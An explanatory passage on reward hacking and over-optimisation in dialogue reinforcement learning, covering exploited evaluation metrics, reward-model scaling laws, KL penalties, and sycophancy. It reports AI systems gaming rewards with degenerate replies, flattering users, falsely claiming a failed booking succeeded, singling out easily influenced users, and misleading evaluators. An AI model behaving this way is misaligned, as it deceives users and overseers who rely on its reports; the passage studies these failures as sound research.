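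The selected policies had settled on three kinds of strategy. Deriu and colleagues classified 13 of the 18 cases as fixed replies, where the policy gave the same response to every message, such as "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" In three cases the policy copied parts of the conversation, sometimes changing "you" to "I". In the other two it used a template, such as "I'm not sure if I'd like to" followed by words from the conversation.

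The table compares some of these strategies with human replies. ATT is a metric trained to tell human replies from machine ones, and MAUDE is another learned metric of reply quality. USR has three versions. MLM scores how natural the words are, RET scores whether the reply belongs to the conversation, and FULL combines the two. The last column gives each metric's correlation with human ratings of ordinary replies by people and chatbots.

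| Metric | Conversations | Strategy | Score of human replies | Score of strategy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT | PersonaChat | Fixed reply | 0.0024 | 0.813 | −0.10 |
| MAUDE | DailyDialog | Fixed reply | 0.898 | 0.985 | 0.21 |
| USR MLM | PersonaChat | Fixed reply | 0.267 | 0.852 | 0.30 |
| USR RET | PersonaChat | Fixed reply | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.61 |
| USR RET | DailyDialog | Copying | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.56 |
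| USR FULL | DailyDialog | Template | 7.904 | 7.091 | 0.56 |

The strategy beat the human replies in 15 of the 18 cases. Deriu and colleagues selected the best of ten runs, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. They write that the chatbot "almost always" ended in one of the three strategies but give no count of runs.

Their label "fixed reply" also fits some of the 13 cases only loosely. In eight cases, a single reply made up at least 70% of the policy's output. The share was lower in the other five, and in one of them the most common reply made up only 1%. Some of those five policies may have repeated a style or a set of words in varying order, as Deriu and colleagues found for ATT on PersonaChat.

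### Why agreement with people on ordinary replies is not enough

These results support the more general argument that a metric's scores can agree well with human judgements of ordinary replies but be wrong for replies nobody would write, and that optimisation will move the policy towards those replies. Each part of this argument needs checking, because the most striking numbers are not always the best evidence for it.

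The fixed reply that scored 0.813 on ATT was a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words, while human replies scored 0.0024. But ATT's correlation with human ratings on those conversations was slightly negative, so it was already useless for ordinary replies, and its failure is weak evidence about metrics that work. USR RET is a fairer test because its correlations with human ratings were between 0.52 and 0.61, and policies scored higher than human replies on it in all three collections. The PersonaChat result is the most reliable of the three, because in the other two collections the published human scores are identical to those of a retrieval chatbot on five of the six metrics, which may be a mistake.

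A good correlation offers little protection because researchers calculate it from a small sample of ordinary replies. Deriu and colleagues used 600 to 800 rated replies per collection. If chatbots produce a certain kind of bad reply once in 100,000 replies, a sample of 600 has less than a 1% chance of including it. When the sample misses it, the correlation is the same whether the metric would score that reply 0 or 1, but a policy trained on the metric could learn to produce the reply often if it scores 1.

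Random errors in an evaluator's scores would not be enough to make quality fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the case where a score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed. If the correlation between score and quality is $r$, a reply that scores 1 point above average is on average $r^2$ points better than average, or 0.36 points when the correlation is 0.6. Choosing higher-scoring replies would then improve quality, but by less than the scores suggest. For quality to fall, the errors must be of another kind, for instance errors that grow as replies become less like those the evaluator learned from.

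A learned reward trained on artificial examples of bad dialogue may still miss copied replies. Khandelwal trained one part of a learned reward to recognise irrelevant dialogue, using conversations altered by swapping in pieces of others or shuffling the order. A network can learn to detect those changes without learning to detect a reply that repeats the user's own words.

The fixed replies fit the argument less well than the copied ones, because many are sentences that people do write. "What do you like to do in your spare time?" is reasonable in many conversations. The policy is degenerate because it produces this reply in all of them, which a metric that scores one reply at a time cannot detect. Even a perfect evaluator of single replies might reward such a policy if one reply suited nearly every message. To prevent this, the reward has to depend on many replies at once, or the evaluator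 has to keep learning from the policy's current replies, as the discriminator of Li and colleagues did.

Optimisation does not always find the replies that score highest. On DailyDialog, USR FULL gave 9.4 points to a program that copied the conversation and 7.9 to human replies, but the policy ended with a template that scored 7.1. At least in this case, USR FULL probably appeared more robust than the other metrics because training missed its largest weakness. BlenderBot may rarely have copied whole passages, which would have given policy gradient few such replies to reinforce.

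### Over-optimisation of reward models

In RLHF, the reward model is also a learned evaluator, and developers usually train it before the policy starts to change. Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy moves further from the original model. Asking people to judge every version would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label comparisons between replies and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

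They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method, best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is called over-optimisation. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, the gold score under reinforcement learning was approximately

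$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ how quickly it is lost. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. For best-of-$n$, the formula has $\beta d$ in place of $\beta \log d$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

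The decline in the gold score is good evidence that the proxies' errors were more than random noise. It is weaker evidence of degenerate behaviour, since the replies could have become repetitive, too long or just worse. The gold model also replaced human judges, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where people reward the wrong thing, such as flattery.

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The same formula described how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to human ones, and fitted much better than a quadratic curve.

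### Longer answers

If the longer answer was usually the better one in the comparisons people made, a reward model could learn that longer is always better, and a policy trained on it would keep adding words long after they had stopped helping. Gao and colleagues give this as an illustration and add that they had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

Length could also correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. The policy could then earn reward by writing more without adding information. The extra words would not improve the reply at any length, whereas in the first case they help up to a point.

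The 2024 study found that correcting the reward for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. When the reward is corrected for one feature, the model can still exploit others. The study also found that smaller models, and models kept closer to the original, relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

Overlong answers resemble the 40-turn loops in Shimoyama and colleagues' work, but the causes differ. Those loops collected more reward because every turn added a positive amount. A reward model usually gives a whole reply one score, so extra words increase the reward only if the model has learned to score longer replies higher.

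### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while $\beta$ shrank. A small reduction in $\beta$ can have a large effect. In a hypothetical case where $\beta$ falls from a third of $\alpha$ to a quarter, the peak moves from $d = 7.4$ to $d = 20$ and the gold score there doubles. Making the policy larger had little effect on over-optimisation.

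More comparisons also helped once there were at least about 2,000; with fewer, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but going through the same ones four times did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how quickly the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score achievable with a proxy grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6, and another 500-fold increase would raise it to 4.3.

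For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted replies from the original model rather than training a policy.

Their theory also implies that optimisation should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer with ten times as much data can therefore move the policy only slightly further before risking exploitation of the proxy's errors.

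These limits apply to comparisons chosen in advance. Developers can instead stop partway, ask people to compare the current policy's replies, and train a new reward model on the results. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the final gold score is higher by

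$$\beta\, d \log k$$

At the old peak the gold score is $\beta d$, so two rounds would raise it by about 69%. This figure is predicted from the formula, not measured, and Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail if the rounds became too short. Fresh labels should help most with errors on unfamiliar replies, because people judge those replies before the policy has settled on them. They would help less with a reply that is acceptable each time but appears in every conversation, unless the people comparing replies see several conversations at once.

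## Rewards from people's reactions and the penalty for leaving the original model

People show what they think of a chatbot without being asked, by laughing, complaining, writing at length or leaving. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used such reactions as a reward, so users didn't have to rate replies. The chatbots they trained this way talked nonsense unless a KL penalty kept them close to the original model. Developers later used this penalty in RLHF.

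### Reading a reward from the user's response

Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots on a website where people could talk to them about anything. They collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply, then calculated a reward from the text.

| What earned reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| A question in the chatbot's reply | 0.157 |
| Laughter in the user's response | 0.153 |
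| Number of words in the user's response | 0.148 |
| Positive sentiment in the user's response | 0.142 |
| Sentiment that improved during the conversation | 0.142 |
| Similar meaning in the user's message and the reply | 0.138 |
| Length of the conversation | 0.120 |

Jaques and colleagues measured sentiment with a network that had learned to predict the emojis in tweets. Most of their reward terms depend on how the user responds, which a chatbot can influence but not control. However, a chatbot can earn the reward for asking questions by itself, and they warned that this term was easy to exploit. The similarity term has the same weakness, because a chatbot could score highest on it by copying the user's message.

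The chatbots learned only from the recorded conversations. A program that learns while it talks to the public can pick up abusive language, so Jaques and colleagues wanted to test theirs before releasing them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the more practical reason that people would find it very tedious to teach a policy early in training, when it talks mostly nonsense. Recordings also let researchers apply new rewards to old conversations.

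### Overestimated words and endless questions

The simplest version used Q-learning to choose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000, based on the word's estimated reward. If all the words are equally good and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest estimate will be about 4 points too high. A chatbot that can try out its choices soon receives a lower reward than estimated for that word and corrects the estimate. Training on fixed recordings doesn't allow this correction, so the chatbot may come to favour words that nobody used in that position, because their estimates are based on the least evidence.

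The trained chatbot asked a question at every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. When a user told it "yes, i want to talk to you!", it replied "where did you say to me?"

This behaviour probably had two causes. The chatbot asked constant questions because a question earned reward whoever the user was. Its broken English more likely came from bad estimates than from the reward, because users' reactions to this chatbot were only about average for the experiment and nothing in the formula rewarded long replies.

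### What the penalty gained, and what it didn't

Jaques and colleagues' remedy was to maximise

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{c} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\rho$ the original model, $\pi$ the policy and $c$ a constant. Multiplying everything by $c$ gives the reward minus $c$ times the divergence, so $c$ does the same job as the $\beta$ in RLHF. For each word $a$ after the text $s$, the penalty adds $\log \rho(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$ to the reward. The $\rho$ part favours words that the original model considers likely, and the $\pi$ part favours variety.

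They also tried making the estimates more cautious by running the network five times, with different parts randomly switched off each time, and using the lowest result. An alternative method drew a few words from the original model and picked the one with the highest estimate.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with more data in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. They collected 46,061 pairs and kept 45,179 after removing profanity and other unusable messages. In 2019, 90 people gave 718 ratings after at least three turns with each chatbot, and in 2020, 80 people gave 600 ratings after at least six turns. Both groups rated quality, fluency, variety, relevance and empathy from 1 to 7, so the totals below could range from 5 to 35. The last column shows how well users reacted to each chatbot, relative to the average chatbot.

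| Chatbot | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 | Variety, 2020 | Reactions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning | 10.92 | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning, cautious estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 | 1.60 | −0.12 |
| Best of a few likely words | 10.58 | 10.17 | 3.22 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| Softer Q-learning with KL penalty | 14.67 | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

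(The 2019 paper prints a total of 11.91 for plain Q-learning, but its five ratings add up to 10.92.)

The penalty clearly helped in both experiments. The penalised chatbots wrote mostly plausible sentences and became polite and cheerful, with lines such as "i hope you have a great day". A "softer" version of Q-learning, which blends the estimates for all the words instead of taking the highest, made little consistent difference.

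But the original model, with no reinforcement learning, had the best ratings by about 4 points. The 2019 paper mentions only in a footnote that its chatbots were no better than the original in rated quality. In 2020 the chatbots trained with the penalty drew warmer reactions than the original but got lower ratings. Perhaps people answer a compliment politely whatever they think of the conversation. In one published example, the chatbot wishes the user a great day, the user says that is very sweet, and the chatbot replies with a sentence that contains "so excited" twice.

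Variety fell the most. Jaques and colleagues found that all the chatbots trained by reinforcement learning repeated themselves more than the original model. They suspect the chatbots settled on the narrow range of conversations that earned high rewards in a fairly small set of recordings. The penalty therefore reduced the degenerate behaviour but did not remove it.

### Which reactions are worth rewarding

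For the 2020 experiment, Jaques and colleagues designed 30 possible rewards and checked which were higher for replies that users had voted for. Conversation length was not higher for those replies, although it had been part of the 2019 reward. They then trained a separate chatbot on each of eight rewards, always with the penalty for leaving the original model.

Of the eight chatbots, the one rewarded for avoiding repetition did best, with a total of 15.48, still slightly below the original model. The one rewarded for its own positive sentiment, which it could raise without the user's help, did worst, with 12.05. A comparable chatbot trained on the combined rewards scored even lower, at 11.30.

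Jaques and colleagues concluded that reactions are a better source of reward than votes, because users rarely bother to vote. The 2019 ratings support this conclusion. A chatbot trained on users' sentiment scored 15.40, and one trained on votes scored 13.00. In 2020 the sentiment-trained chatbot scored 14.40 and the vote-trained one scored 14.53, with margins of error of about 2 points each. The earlier advantage of reactions may have been due to chance, or it may have shrunk as the votes accumulated.

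In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) went back to practice conversations between two copies of a chatbot, one of them frozen. They rewarded positive sentiment, questions and similarity to the partner's message, and penalised repetition and toxic language. Their chatbot first drew a list of numbers to represent the whole reply and then turned it into words. The hierarchical method used the reward to train both steps, while ordinary policy gradient trained only the choice of words. Training both steps helped with repetition, as Saleh and colleagues had expected, because repetition is a property of whole sentences.

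Training at the level of words on the question reward quickly produced a chatbot that asked the same question over and over. It earned more of that reward than the hierarchical version did, but people rated it lower, giving it 2.39 out of 7 for quality and 2.45 for variety, against 3.27 and 4.47 for the hierarchical version. People rated the hierarchical version higher partly because it was worse at exploiting a bad reward.

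Of the ten chatbots in that comparison, the repetitive one also had the longest conversations, averaging 12.98 turns, but the lowest quality rating. Saleh and colleagues treat a long conversation as a sign of engagement, but people may keep answering a chatbot's questions even when they aren't enjoying the conversation.

They also trained chatbots on all five rewards together, expecting the conflicting aims to be harder to exploit. The hierarchical version scored a total of 14.49 out of 28, against 14.27 for the original model and 13.84 for the word-level version, but a gain of 0.22 is too small to mean much. Training on the toxic language penalty alone had a clearer effect, reducing the share of replies containing swear words from 1.5% to less than 0.5%. Reinforcement learning seems to have worked better here for removing a specific fault than for improving conversation in general.

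### Deriving the penalised policy

The earlier example of the 100 jokes used a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which we can now derive. For one prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for reply $y$. Training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

Now define a candidate for the best policy,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

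where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

If we put this into $J$, the terms in $\rho$ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$.

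This has the same form as Bayes' theorem, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence. Here the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued for this view in their 2022 paper *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Korbak's 2024 thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, lists the paper among its contributions.

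Suppose an ordinary reply has an original probability of 0.99 and a reward of 1, while an odd reply has a probability of 0.01 and, through some mistake in the reward, earns 3. Under the best policy, the odds of the odd reply are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{2/\beta}$$

| β | Probability of the odd reply | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 1.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 7% | 1.14 | 0.08 |
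| 0.5 | 36% | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 2.94 | 4.32 |

The odd reply's share rises abruptly as $\beta$ falls. It becomes the more likely reply when $\beta$ drops below about 0.44, and halving $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises its share from about a third of all replies to nearly all of them.

The rarer a reply is in the original model, the better the penalty protects against it. If the odd reply had started with a probability of one in a million, it would rise to only 0.3% at a $\beta$ of 0.25, but to more than 99% at a $\beta$ of 0.1. The protection grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so a large enough error in the reward can always overcome it.

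The penalty limits how far the policy follows the reward, whether or not the reward is correct. It would hold back the odd reply just as much if that reply really were better and the reward of 3 were not a mistake.

### Fluent text with the wrong aim

When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories cheerfully, with no penalty for departing from the original model, it wrote gibberish. Two continuations of the same passage both began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". With the penalty, the stories were readable. People had judged only how positive the text was, so only the penalty discouraged incoherent writing.

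Choosing $\beta$ was difficult because runs with the same value sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model. For some experiments, the researchers therefore set a target distance and let the program adjust $\beta$ during training. For the cheerful stories, the target was a divergence of 10 nats. This is a generous allowance, since a policy would have the same divergence if it always gave one reply that the original model would give about once in 22,000 samples.

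In one run, a mistake in the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to write the text people would rate worst. The penalty still kept its output close to natural language, and without it the result would probably have been gibberish. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished.

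The summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' model are a subtler case, since the reward came from people and the code was correct. After 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time with news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text better than the model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to mark down inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspect that some raters checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

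Copying did make the summaries accurate. With the trained model, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, against 6 of 30 for the original model on each. Still, Ziegler and colleagues had wanted summaries in the model's own words, and they describe the model as having degenerated to copying. This happened even though the KL penalty was in place throughout. The original model already copied some of the time, so training had examples to reinforce, and copying more often probably added little to the penalty.

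### From melodies to assistants

The penalty came to dialogue research from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Like chatbots, the network repeated itself, and 63% of its notes were in excessively repeated passages. They rewarded it for following the rules of music theory, deducted 100 points for each excessive repetition, and penalised distance from the original network. Repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

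A network trained on the rules alone, with no penalty, lost nearly everything it had learned from real songs. The original network gave the notes it chose an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 options. Jaques and colleagues also used the method to design molecules, but the reward was faulty. The network could score well by writing the letter "N" repeatedly or by writing long chains of carbon atoms, so they added hand-written penalties against both.

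Ziegler and colleagues credit *Sequence Tutor* and the 2019 dialogue paper for their constraint. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also penalises divergence from its original model, partly to keep the policy from writing text unlike anything the reward model has seen. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, follows the method of Ziegler and colleagues and the 2020 summarization paper. It applies the penalty at every token and, in its main version, also mixes in ordinary likelihood training, as the 2017 work on bargaining agents had done.

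In the 2019 dialogue work, the penalty was mainly meant to counter bad estimates from fixed recordings. InstructGPT didn't have that problem because it could generate new replies and have them scored. Its developers instead used the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

*Sequence Tutor* took the idea of this penalty from control theory, where Todorov had published on it in 2007, and Kappen and colleagues and Rawlik and colleagues in 2012. Henderson and colleagues had separately combined reinforcement learning with imitation in 2008 to keep a dialogue system close to its training data. RLHF could therefore well have acquired such a penalty without the chatbot research, even though the chain of citations passes through chatbot papers. A related family of methods penalises each update for moving the policy far from its previous version. This makes training steadier, but the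 policy can still move any distance from the original model in small steps.

Developers no longer agree that the penalty is always needed. DAPO, an open training recipe published in 2025 by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped it for mathematics problems, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from the original model. Such training also needs less protection, because a program that checks the final answer is equally reliable whether the reasoning is strange or ordinary. Other recipes keep the penalty, and *RAGEN-2* still treated it as a normal part of training in 2026.

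Dropping the KL penalty removes one constraint on how the model words its reasoning. Such constraints can hurt performance, as DeepSeek's penalty on mixing languages did, and Sullivan and Koller suggest that their third theorem may explain why. A KL penalty is easier to justify when the reward model is learned, because the policy can over-optimise it.

### Rewarding people for staying

Companies now have far more conversations to learn from than Jaques and colleagues did. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million replies that Meta's BlenderBot had given to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. They labelled a reply good if the user's response met some condition, such as being long or joyful, and trained a classifier to predict the label. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidates for each reply and sent the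 one the classifier rated highest.

In the table, "margin" is the share of comparisons that the new replies won minus the share they lost, according to human judges. A language model classified the behaviour in the other columns, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Condition for a good reply | Margin | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
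| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User responded at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User wrote 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive sentiment, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joy, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting replies that were likely to get any response from the user made the system more controversial and less friendly, and people liked its replies no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial or unfriendly replies provoke the user into answering once more. Selecting replies that were likely to get a joyful response halved the share of controversial ones. They warn that this could also discourage conversations about injustice or bad news, where joy is the wrong response.

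These percentages move in half-point steps, so each is probably based on about 200 replies. If so, the fall from 17% to 8.5% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 17% to 24.5% might be. Judges clearly preferred the replies chosen to prompt a response of at least 20 words, so a signal based on length isn't always harmful. Every version asked for information more often than the original, much like the 2016 chatbot that ended its turns with questions.

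These effects came from fairly mild optimisation. If a chatbot gives some provocative reply 1% of the time, a set of 20 candidates contains it about 18% of the time, so choosing among them can't make it more common than that. Reinforcement learning, which Pang and colleagues did not try, has no such limit, and they warn that it might need safeguards against exploiting the classifier.

### Rewarding people's approval

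An assistant that seeks approval may become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them whether or not they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It thought that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

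Votes were too rare to train on well in 2020, when a few dozen people were testing chatbots. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so votes were plentiful, but they also rewarded flattery. Flattery isn't degenerate in the sense used here, since it can be varied and many users enjoy it. But it has the same cause as the endless questions of 2019. In both cases, the behaviour earned more reward than honest conversation would have.

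In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained assistants to win approval from users simulated by language models. The assistants learned to encourage harmful habits and to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2% of the simulated users were easily influenced, an assistant could learn to recognise them and behave normally with everyone else. Such behaviour would barely show in test results averaged over all users. Real people might not approve as readily as the simulated users did, so the experiment is better evidence of what assistants can learn than of how often they learn it.

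*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper, reported that even ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate them. After being trained to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, the models were better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without being right more often.

Researchers who reran the code for the story questions found that the program cut each story to its first 482 tokens, so in most cases the model didn't have the text it needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story. After training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions and made up evidence for it. When the researchers supplied the missing text, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward.

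That is strong evidence against the original result on this task, but it doesn't settle the wider question. The critics reran only one of the experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. When they restored the cuts in their new setup, accuracy dropped sharply but, unlike in the original experiment, did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. They also accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

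The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because human evaluators often lack the time to read a long source. That does happen, but their model also lacked most of the story, so it couldn't earn reward by being accurate and could only learn to sound convincing. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about what an assistant would learn if it had read a document that its evaluator had skipped.
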